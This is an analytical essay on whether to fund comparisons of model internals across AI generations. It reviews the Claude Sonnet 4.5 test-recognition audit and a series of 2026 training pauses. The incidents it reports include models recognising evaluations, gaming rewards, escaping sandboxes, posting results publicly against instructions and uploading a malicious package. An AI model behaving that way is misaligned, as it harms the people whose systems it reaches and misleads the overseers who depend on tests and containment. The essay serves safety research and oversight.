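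A screen that flags nearly every pair of models provides almost no evidence of danger. If it flags 99% of dangerous successors and 98% of harmless ones, a flag raises the chance that a successor is dangerous from 1% to 1.01%. The developer would run the causal check on 980 successors out of 1,000 instead of 305, and would learn only what the check could have shown without the screen.

A screen that raises no flag is more useful, but it doesn't show that the model is safe. In the original example, the screen misses 2 of the 10 dangerous successors and the causal check wrongly clears another 2.4, so almost half of them would go ahead.

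### Test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The closest real case is in Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the company's published report on how it tested the model. The report describes an audit of the model's internals before release, which was the first for a frontier model as far as Anthropic knew.

The researchers compared an early snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on text into an assistant, with the finished model. Both have the same architecture, so one sparse autoencoder worked for both. They ranked its features by how much their average activity had grown on several sets of prompts. Features for fake or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text and AI safety discussions were among those that grew most on scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. The features hardly changed on ordinary documents, which serve as a rough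 null baseline.

The top-ten lists also included word fragments and the colons after field names in data files, so the researchers still had to judge which features to study.

In a test with 100 scenarios that tempted the finished model to misbehave, it took no misaligned actions, but more than 80% of the time it wrote that it seemed to be facing a test. Its good behaviour might have depended on recognising the test. To find out, the researchers suppressed fourteen directions in the model's activations, one at a time. Ten came from autoencoder features. The researchers made the other four by subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for its opposite, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

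| Test | How often Sonnet 4.5 called it a test | Misaligned actions, unaltered | Misaligned actions with a direction suppressed | Claude Sonnet 4, the predecessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tempting scenarios | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction | about 11% |
| 50 research sabotage scenarios | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not reported |

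When the researchers suppressed ten random features just as strongly on the tempting scenarios, the model took no misaligned actions. This is good evidence that the effect came from these particular directions rather than from disturbing the network in general.

In a separate experiment, an automated auditor asked the model to improve a content filter and gave it real user data marked "do not use". The unaltered model left the data out. When the feature for fake or suspicious content was suppressed, the model trained on the data and acknowledged that this broke the policy.

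Another possible explanation is that suppression somewhat damaged the model's reasoning. In one scenario, the altered model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should. The researchers therefore checked whether the features also matter without intervention. They used the early snapshot because the finished model identified so many scenarios as tests that too few other responses remained to analyse. From 1,000 responses, they excluded those that mentioned a test and checked whether the features' activity predicted which of the rest were misaligned. The prediction was better than chance, but weak. Anthropic concludes that recognising tests accounts for some of the model's good behaviour and that much of it has other causes.

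By the standard above, the steering result would support a full re-evaluation. The prediction was too weak to support a pause, and the researchers didn't show the unaltered model failing on new, realistic inputs.

Anthropic also argued for release on the grounds that, even with test recognition suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 behaved no worse than Sonnet 4, which was already in use. This comparison is useful because it can support a release even if the successor's good behaviour isn't fully genuine. But the researchers chose the steering strengths by trial and error, and a model may recognise tests in ways that the fourteen steering directions don't cover. A more capable successor could also do more damage at the same rate of misbehaviour.

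The internal comparison was between two stages of one model. Anthropic compared Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4 directly by another method, the model diff amplification that Goodfire proposed for finding rare behaviours. It works on logits, the raw scores a model gives to each possible next token:

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

The amplified score for a possible next token is the new model's score plus α times its difference from the old model's score. Setting α to 0 leaves the new model unchanged, while setting it to 1 doubles every difference from the old model. For example, if the old model gives a token a score of 1 and the new model gives it 2, the amplified score with α at 1 is 3. The amplified model called the scenarios a test more often than Sonnet 4.5 did, and often sooner. In one case, Sonnet 4.5 worked through a scenario without mentioning a test, while the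 amplified model remarked that somebody seemed to have designed it to apply pressure. The method uses the models' next-token scores but not their activations, so part of the warning was available without examining the models' internals.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found that Sonnet 4.5 was not notably better than earlier models at recognising tests when asked to. Anthropic infers that the ability already existed near the start of post-training and then became more prominent. A search for features found only in the newer model might well have missed this change, because the older snapshot already had the relevant features.

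### What later system cards add

Anthropic's next small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, raised the same problem. In three families of scenarios, including blackmail, the model so often wrote that it was in a test that Anthropic declined to report full results, according to a passage from the system card quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The company didn't trust the results to show how the model would behave in a real case. A developer could adopt a general rule that once a model recognises a test, a good score on it no longer counts towards release.

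In 2026, Anthropic again trained a sparse autoencoder on a snapshot from post-training, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic used gradients to find the features that mattered causally, and their labels included "security bypass", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The summary does not describe a comparison with the model's predecessor.

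In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment). Most of the tasks were impossible to solve without escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

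The sandbox scores might have improved because the model respects boundaries better, because it recognises tests more often, or both. The experiment from the Sonnet 4.5 card could help separate these explanations. Researchers would suppress test recognition in Mythos 5.2, rerun the sandbox scenarios, and see how far the rate rises from 3.1% back towards 21%. Anthropic says it uses interpretability research to judge these models, along with monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing.

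### What triggers a re-evaluation today

Anthropic, OpenAI and the European Union all have rules on when a developer must examine a model more closely. None of the triggers described below is a change in a model's internals.

Anthropic works under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), whose thresholds mostly concern capabilities. One is whether a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, and another concerns how much AI speeds up the company's own research. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) explains that the company publishes a system card with each model release and a risk report every three to six months.

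Anthropic often makes these judgements by comparing a model with the one before. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 places the model below the threshold for new weapons partly because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of its weaknesses. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects that Anthropic gathers a lot of data for such decisions without saying which number would have crossed the threshold. In one exercise, graders estimated that expert teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their results without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. He agrees that the model falls short of the threshold, but doubts that this method will catch a sudden jump in advance.

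Anthropic's safety argument also includes the carry-over premise of iterative deployment. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that experience with earlier models makes severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment unlikely in the current ones. The limitations it lists include the possibility that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale" and that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Under those conditions, experience with earlier models would mislead, so a comparison of internals would be directly relevant to this claim. Anthropic did lower its confidence that summer, but based on behaviour rather than internals. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

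Crossing a threshold doesn't necessarily lead to a pause. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays Nathan Calvin's complaint that the third version of the RSP abandons Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also sets levels of dangerous capability. On August 7, 2026, the company determined that its model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it then required monitoring whenever anyone ran the model with tools. That month it announced it would revise the framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November a model had to pass a safety review to move from research to internal use and from there to the public. OpenAI had also introduced safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and it required stronger evidence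 of aligned behaviour throughout training.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes activation classifiers that examine a model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass possible problems to more thorough automated investigators. The whole system adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the activity it monitors. The classifiers could detect a dangerous pattern that the developer already knows how to recognise, but they examine only one running model, so they don't show whether a new model does something differently from its predecessor.

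The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose safety chapter Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drew up, comes closest to addressing successor models. The European Commission says the chapter concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopaedia article, these companies must let independent outsiders evaluate a model unless they can't find a qualified evaluator or can show that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code. They show this partly through comparable performance on benchmarks. *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that companies don't have to publish summaries of their safety reports for "similarly safe or safer" models.

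Exemptions like this make sense for minor updates, which hardly need a new outside evaluation. But the code could also exempt a successor that matches its predecessor's scores through a different mechanism. Regulators could partly address this by asking for evidence about internals when the successor is much larger or often recognises tests. The tools are too unreliable for regulators to demand proof yet that the mechanism is unchanged. It would be more realistic to require companies to report any steering experiment that changed safety-relevant behaviour.

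### What prompted the pauses of 2026

Both companies interrupted work on advanced models several times in 2026. Most of these interruptions affected reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks.

| When | Company | What it stopped or reversed | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Three days of RL training on Mythos Preview | The model was gaming its rewards |
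| April | Anthropic | Changes to RL tasks, for about a month | Faulty tasks were arriving faster than staff could check them |
| By July | OpenAI | Internal use of a model built for long tasks | It had bypassed restrictions in ways that tests had missed |
| August | OpenAI | RL on models meant for release, for two weeks | A break-in by its agents, and Astra's possible cyber abilities |
| August | Anthropic | External cyber evaluations, and riskier RL tasks for several weeks | Claude models had gained access to real systems without permission |
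| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, for 11 days | A model in training had reached the internet |

Almost all the evidence was behaviour that somebody had already observed. OpenAI's August pause is a partial exception. OpenAI paused because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but also because of preliminary evidence of what Astra might be able to do. That evidence gave OpenAI a warning before Astra had caused any comparable harm.

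The closest thing to an early warning about how a model was changing came from Anthropic's February rollback. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to earn a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. The researchers noticed the problem by reading the model's output. They returned to an earlier checkpoint and changed the training tasks, losing three days of training.

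OpenAI's long-task model behaved worse than its predecessors' record suggested it would. Earlier models usually stopped when a sandbox blocked them, but the new one often kept trying. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a case in which the model was told to post its results only on Slack. It spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, then posted them publicly on GitHub. OpenAI turned such failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sessions, and later restored limited access. The company fairly treats the episode as support for iterative deployment, since limited use revealed what its tests had missed, but the warning came after the model had broken out of its sandbox.

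In September, a model in training exploited a faulty network setting to reach the internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and that somebody began to review it three minutes later. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, gives the length of the pause that followed. The monitoring system's first layer examines activations, so internal evidence may have contributed to the alert, but the alert concerned something the model was doing at that moment.

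The conditions for restarting were also mainly about containment. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it needed the time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. OpenAI moved its work into more isolated environments for similar reasons. In August, it also kept its largest planned training run on hold until smaller runs had produced more evidence of alignment. That condition concerns the model itself, so a comparison of internals could in principle have been part of the evidence.

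It is hard to say whether such a comparison would have warned Anthropic about Mythos 5. In the most serious of its incidents, the model was working on a security exercise and had been wrongly told that it had no internet access. It uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most Python programmers install software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its later assessment, Anthropic admits that its checks before release "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. None of its tests had used a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no permitted solution.

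In that investigation, researchers learned the most by restarting the model from points in the recorded session, editing the evidence in front of it, and watching whether its actions changed, which didn't involve its internals. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged more possible harm but carried on much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Developers could run the same test on a predecessor and its successor to see directly what the behaviour depends on in each. In a simulated version of a similar exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was a simulation, which in this case was true.

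The interpretability results were weaker. They suggested that some of Mythos 5's statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. The researchers already had the transcript and knew which moments to examine, while a reviewer before release would have had neither advantage.

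## Whether to invest in comparing internals

Few researchers compare models' internals. Shallow Review's *Model diffing*, part of a 2025 survey of AI safety research, estimates the equivalent of 10 to 30 people working full time. There seems to be no newer estimate. Also in 2025, an interviewer for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours said that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations, had grown from a handful of people to potentially hundreds in about five years.

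Even 10 to 30 probably overstates the effort that goes into comparing models with their scaled-up successors, because Shallow Review defines model diffing as the study of what fine-tuning changes. It also says fine-tuning is practical to study because most parameters stay the same, which keeps the difference small and lets researchers use more computationally demanding methods. That advantage doesn't apply to a larger model trained from scratch. Comparing a model with its larger successor is therefore fairly new work, and most of the published arguments about whether to fund it concern interpretability in general.

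### The case for spending more

Jiralerspong and Bricken's argument is mainly about how to use reviewers' time. In its post about their work, Anthropic compares a reviewer to the final editor of an encyclopaedia, who reads only the new entries because most of the new edition repeats a trusted old one. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend doing the same for models, in a procedure they call "screen-and-verify". A comparison produces a long list of possible differences, then researchers use steering and ordinary tests to find the few that matter. They want developers to do this in addition to behavioural evaluations.

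The encyclopaedia comparison is a little too favourable. Adding material on the French Revolution doesn't make an old entry on Napoleon wrong, but an old feature in a network can become dangerous if the successor model uses it in a new way.

Jiralerspong and Bricken's best evidence is the copyright feature in GPT-OSS, which they hadn't been looking for. But the difference also showed in the models' answers, since GPT-OSS often refused requests for copyrighted text and the DeepSeek model tried to fulfil them. Qwen's refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square was visible in its answers too. A black-box search of outputs might well have found both, so these examples don't show that comparing internals can reveal differences beyond the reach of such a search.

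Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a much broader case in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He describes a race between interpretability and the intelligence of AI models, and traces many of the risks of AI to developers' inability to see why a model does what it does. He compares questioning a model about whether it is deceptive to asking somebody whether they are a terrorist. The answer may be informative, but nobody should rely on it.

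Amodei wants something like an MRI scan for AI, which would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model before and after training it to fix a problem, as a doctor scans a patient before and after treatment. This would compare internals over time, though within one model rather than between two generations. Amodei would bet strongly on interpretability reaching this point within five to ten years, and Anthropic's goal is to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

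Amodei urges OpenAI and Google DeepMind to put more resources into interpretability and calls for many more academics to work on it, since much of the research needs little computing power. He wants governments to require companies to disclose how they use interpretability before a release. But he opposes making interpretability scans compulsory for now, because it isn't clear what a law should require. He openly acknowledges a commercial interest, since Anthropic hopes that customers who need explanations for decisions will prefer its models.

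He supports his optimism with an experiment in which one team hid a flaw in a model and other teams had to find it. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, described what seems to be the same experiment to 80,000 Hours. Most of the teams found the model's hidden goal, and the winning team had a sparse autoencoder. But a contest among a few teams can't show how much the tool helped, and autoencoders helped very little in Sheshadri and colleagues' much larger set of tests.

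Anthropic has since made more modest claims, at least for this method. In its March 2026 post, it calls the method "not a silver bullet" and expects only that it could become a useful part of an auditor's toolkit. Amodei hopes that the whole field, not this method alone, will be able to reliably detect most problems by 2027. Still, a screening tool that Anthropic hadn't yet applied to a frontier model is far from that goal.

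### One imperfect check among several

Nanda once believed something close to Amodei's argument that developers have to look inside AI systems. On this view, a deceptive AI could say whatever people wanted to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal computations. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), a post partly inspired by Amodei's essay, Nanda calls this an isolated demand for rigour, because people who reason this way hold behavioural tests to a strict standard that they don't apply to interpretability.

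He thinks the main difficulty is that the developer has to prove a model contains no deceptive circuit. Finding one would be informative, but researchers who find none may have missed it. Even if they understood 99% of the model, the circuit could be in the remaining 1%. Without a breakthrough, he expects neither kind of method to give high reliability, something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, against superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He isn't very confident of this, because it is a forecast about future research.

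Nanda still wants interpretability in the portfolio of safety methods, partly because it may fail in different cases from the others. Suppose behavioural tests miss 30% of dangerous models and a comparison of internals misses 70% (the figures are invented). If the two fail independently, both miss only 0.3 × 0.7 = 21%, so the comparison catches nearly a third of the dangerous models that the tests miss. If the comparison catches only models that the tests also catch, the combined miss rate stays at 30%.

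Which of these is closer to the truth probably depends on the danger. If a mechanism activates only on a rare trigger, test prompts without the trigger will reveal nothing in the model's answers and may reveal nothing in its activations, so the two checks would tend to fail together. But a mechanism for recognising tests is active during the test itself, so the activations could reveal it even when the answers look perfect. This is the best reason to expect comparisons of internals to add something, and it applies much more to this kind of danger than to others.

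Nanda's team had hoped to reverse-engineer networks almost completely, but in December 2025 it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why it had changed direction. It now works on problems directly relevant to safety and measures progress on concrete tasks, such as finding a hidden goal that other researchers have planted. Its experience with sparse autoencoders was a large part of the reason. The team spent much of 2024 on them and, for the first six months or so, judged them mainly by how accurately they could rebuild activations from a few features. The scores improved, but the team felt it had learned little about whether the tool was useful.

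The researchers learned more once they tested the autoencoders on practical tasks. For instance, they had predicted that a classifier built on a few interpretable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one, but it generally didn't. They cut back the work because the results didn't seem to justify the field's investment.

They did find one good use for autoencoders. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that autoencoders work well when researchers don't know what is happening in a model and want unexpected hypotheses, but that simpler methods are the better choice when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. His example is the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where a direction made from two contrasting prompts worked as well as anything from an autoencoder.

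Nanda's criticism of autoencoders applies least to the first stage of a comparison, because the reviewer doesn't yet know what has changed between the old model and its successor. Shallow Review lists him among the people working on model diffing. He told 80,000 Hours that he had moved from seeing a low chance of interpretability being an incredibly big deal to seeing a high chance of it being a medium big deal. He also said he didn't want people to scale down investment massively.

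Nanda also co-authored the study in which a language model that read two models' answers did about as well as a method using a sparse autoencoder. That result is a reason not to fund an expensive method of comparing outputs when a simple one does about as well. It isn't evidence against comparing internals, because Kempf and colleagues gave both methods only the answers. They think access to the models' internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption about the user's gender that both methods missed. They also say that nobody has tested their methods thoroughly enough to use them alone for a safety audit.

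One reader of *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argued that experiments like this may overstate how well black-box methods work. Companies put far more work into making a commercial model's answers sound friendly than researchers put into a model organism's. Asking a model about its hidden goals may therefore work in the laboratory but fail on a commercial model, while the commercial model's activations remain informative. Nanda agreed in principle, but replied that he had chosen black-box ideas he thought could still work on such models.

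### The complaint about poor returns

Two other critics, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, recommend spending less on mechanistic interpretability and planning as though it won't succeed. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), published in the online magazine AI Frontiers, they wrote that the returns from more than a decade of interpretability work had been "roughly nonexistent".

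Critics doubt that people can understand a model's internals, for a theoretical reason and a historical one. The theoretical reason is that an advanced model's parameters take up several terabytes, while an explanation that a person can use has to fit in about a paragraph. If such a short explanation were accurate, they argue, nobody would have needed so large a model. Researchers can shorten an explanation by keeping only the main patterns, but this leaves out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

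The history of research on models' internals is a series of methods that looked promising and then disappointed. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly determined a network's decision. A 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random values, so the maps can't have shown much of what the network had learned. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated one neuron in BERT, but the pattern vanished when they switched to another set of texts. In 2023, a team at DeepMind spent months finding the components behind a single task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, but those components did worse at the task when its format changed slightly. Korznikov and colleagues' later work on partly random autoencoders would also fit on this list.

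The argument from size is weaker against comparing two models, because reviewers don't need to explain either model completely. They might only want to know whether the new model's refusals depend on recognising a test, which a paragraph can answer. The point about unusual cases still applies, since crosscoders tend to leave out rare features.

Hendrycks and Hiscott would also keep some research on internals. They prefer representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity across many neurons that represent something like honesty, then strengthens or suppresses them without tracing the circuits that produce them. Hendrycks has worked on this approach. The Sonnet 4.5 audit's use of directions made from contrasting prompts is similar to it, so both supporters and critics of mechanistic interpretability can claim the audit as a success.

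A developer could accept their whole article and still compare successive models by finding the direction for "this is a test" in each one and suppressing it. But the developer would have to know which concept to look for, and Jiralerspong and Bricken want to find differences that nobody has thought of. Funding representation engineering would produce better answers to known questions. Crosscoders might uncover new questions, but they would also produce many false leads.

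Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) responds to Nanda's list of twenty ways interpretability might help. Segerie disagrees with most of them. His general objection is that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it, especially when countering a model that only pretends to share its makers' goals.

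Recognising tests may be an exception. The obvious alternative to suppressing a model's awareness of a test is to write tests it can't tell from real use, but Nanda's team thinks it is very difficult to make them realistic enough, at least in the long run. Segerie wrote two years before the Sonnet 4.5 audit, in which suppressing test recognition brought out misbehaviour that the ordinary test hadn't shown. His objection now needs at least one qualification, though the audit doesn't prove him wrong about the other uses on the list.

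### Testing and monitoring instead

*The Limited Upside of Interpretability*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a reason to spend on behavioural testing instead. It argues that the most efficient way to predict what a complex agent will do in an environment is generally to run it in that exact environment. The outcome depends on a long interaction between the agent and the environment, and studying the agent's internals may not provide a quicker way to predict it.

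This argument is persuasive about prediction but less helpful before a release, because running a successor in its exact environment means releasing it. Developers can come close with replayed sessions or a limited release, and the closer they come, the less a comparison of internals adds. The remaining reason to compare internals is that the model may still be able to tell these conditions from a full release.

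Another option is AI control, which tries to limit the damage an AI could do even if it were working against its developers. A control researcher commenting on Nanda's post said that interpretability had received unreasonable emphasis for years. The researcher argued that besides finding a deceptive AI, a developer might need to convince other people of the finding or safely get useful work out of a model it knows is scheming, and that interpretability doesn't obviously help much with either.

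Nanda thinks that monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, is probably an easier way to make progress. The commenter agrees that this works well when available, but expects that the most dangerous models may reason in a form that people can't read. If so, developers would lose one of the easiest alternatives to examining activations.

A funder convinced that internals matter still has to choose which uses of them to fund. Talking to 80,000 Hours, Nanda called probes a simple, boring technique that works. His team used them on jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The models complied with harmful requests while still representing them as harmful, so a probe could detect the harm even though the refusal mechanism had failed. Probes take so little compute that they can run every time somebody uses the model. Comparisons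 between generations would compete with this kind of work for the same specialists.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Much of the dispute comes down to a few quantities that nobody has measured. The value of running a comparison before each release is roughly

benefit = d × u × h × a × L

where d is the share of successors with a dangerous change and u is the share of those changes that tests and output searches miss. Of the changes they miss, the comparison catches a share h. The chance that the developer then acts in time is a, and L is the harm this would prevent.

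Suppose everyone agrees that d is 1% and that L is 1,000 units, where one unit is the cost of fully investigating a false alarm. Three people who differ on the remaining quantities might calculate as follows (all the figures are invented):

| View | Missed by tests (u) | Caught by comparison (h) | Developer acts (a) | Benefit per release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful | 50% | 80% | 80% | 3.2 units |
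| Middling | 20% | 50% | 50% | 0.5 units |
| Doubtful | 5% | 20% | 20% | 0.02 units |

If the tool raises a false alarm on 30% of harmless successors, investigating the false alarms costs about 0.3 units per release, not counting the cost of running the comparison. The first two people would probably use the tool and the third wouldn't. The hopeful estimate is 160 times the doubtful one, although all three agree on how common dangerous successors are and how much harm they would do.

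Research on the tools can raise h and reduce false alarms, but it doesn't affect u. For the doubtful person, even a perfect tool whose warnings developers always heeded would be worth only 0.5 units. Better behavioural tests reduce u, which makes releases safer and leaves less for a comparison to find.

**How often tests miss the change.** Nobody has a figure for u. Wang and colleagues' toxic persona feature and the Sonnet 4.5 audit are reasons to think it isn't zero. Almost all the pauses of 2026 followed behaviour that somebody had seen, but this is weak evidence that u is low, because a dangerous change that nobody has noticed can't cause a pause. The pauses show that watching behaviour finds many problems, but they don't show how many remain.

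### Whether the tools can keep up with the models

The tools may come too late by Amodei's dates. His estimate of five to ten years from April 2025 puts them between 2030 and 2035, but he thought that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. This risk is one of his reasons for supporting controls on chip exports to China. If the United States had a lead of one or two years, it could use some of that time to work on interpretability before going further. In his later essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in four years.

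Progress on the tools is harder to measure. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, about 3% of the billion or more concepts that Amodei estimates even a small model may contain. But Nanda's team spent months improving its autoencoders' scores without learning whether the autoencoders were useful, so a rising count of features wouldn't show that developers were catching up.

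More capable models could also speed up the research. Nanda says he can't predict what large numbers of AIs doing research would achieve, and mentions that they might inspect every feature in detail. People would then no longer need to read thousands of descriptions, but the developer would have to trust the AIs that read them.

### What false alarms cost

Jiralerspong and Bricken accept more false alarms because they think missing a danger is worse. How much worse depends on when somebody discovers that the alarm was false. Suppose that Qwen had been the successor in their comparison with Llama and that checking one feature takes 15 minutes. Checking the 251 features that a Claude model selected would take one person about 63 hours. Checking all 5,129 active, interpretable features would take about 1,280 hours, or 32 working weeks. A large company could do either, though the second would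 occupy a noticeable part of a field with 10 to 30 full-time researchers.

A false alarm that lasts until the release decision does far more harm than one dismissed earlier, since it could cause a needless re-evaluation or pause. Several such alarms might also lead managers to ignore the tool. The case for investment therefore depends more on how easily researchers can dismiss harmless features than on how many features a comparison flags.

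### Whether a developer would act on the result

Amodei hopes that interpretability will help settle arguments about risk. He thinks the debate over deceptive AI is polarised partly because nobody can catch a model "red-handed" in a deceitful thought, which leaves people with theoretical arguments that some find compelling and others laughable. But the commenter who works on AI control is somewhat sceptical that evidence from anything other than behaviour would convince people.

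Nanda imagines that a model is known to have put a serious security flaw into important monitoring code. It may only have been confused. He thinks nobody will respond properly without a rigorous account of what happened and why. Studying internals to explain such an incident may be easier to fund than studying them to warn of one that hasn't happened.

The events of 2026 give the commenter some support, since none of the company rules described earlier requires re-evaluating a model because its internals have changed. But companies have had little strong evidence from model internals to act on, so their record doesn't show how they would treat a tool with a known error rate. Their record does count against Amodei's prediction that if the United States and China reached powerful AI at the same time, the incentives would make any slowdown essentially impossible. Anthropic and OpenAI have since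 interrupted training for days or weeks while competing with each other, though mostly after something had gone wrong.

People who expect a sharp break between safe and dangerous AI, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, have a further reason to doubt that comparing internals is worthwhile, because finding no change wouldn't reassure them. For them, a comparison would be useful only if it raised an alarm while people could still correct the AI.

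In most cases a developer wouldn't have to act on an internal signal alone, because researchers could use it to choose the next test. But if the successor model detected every test, the developer would have to either base the decision on the internal evidence alone or release the model and observe its behaviour.
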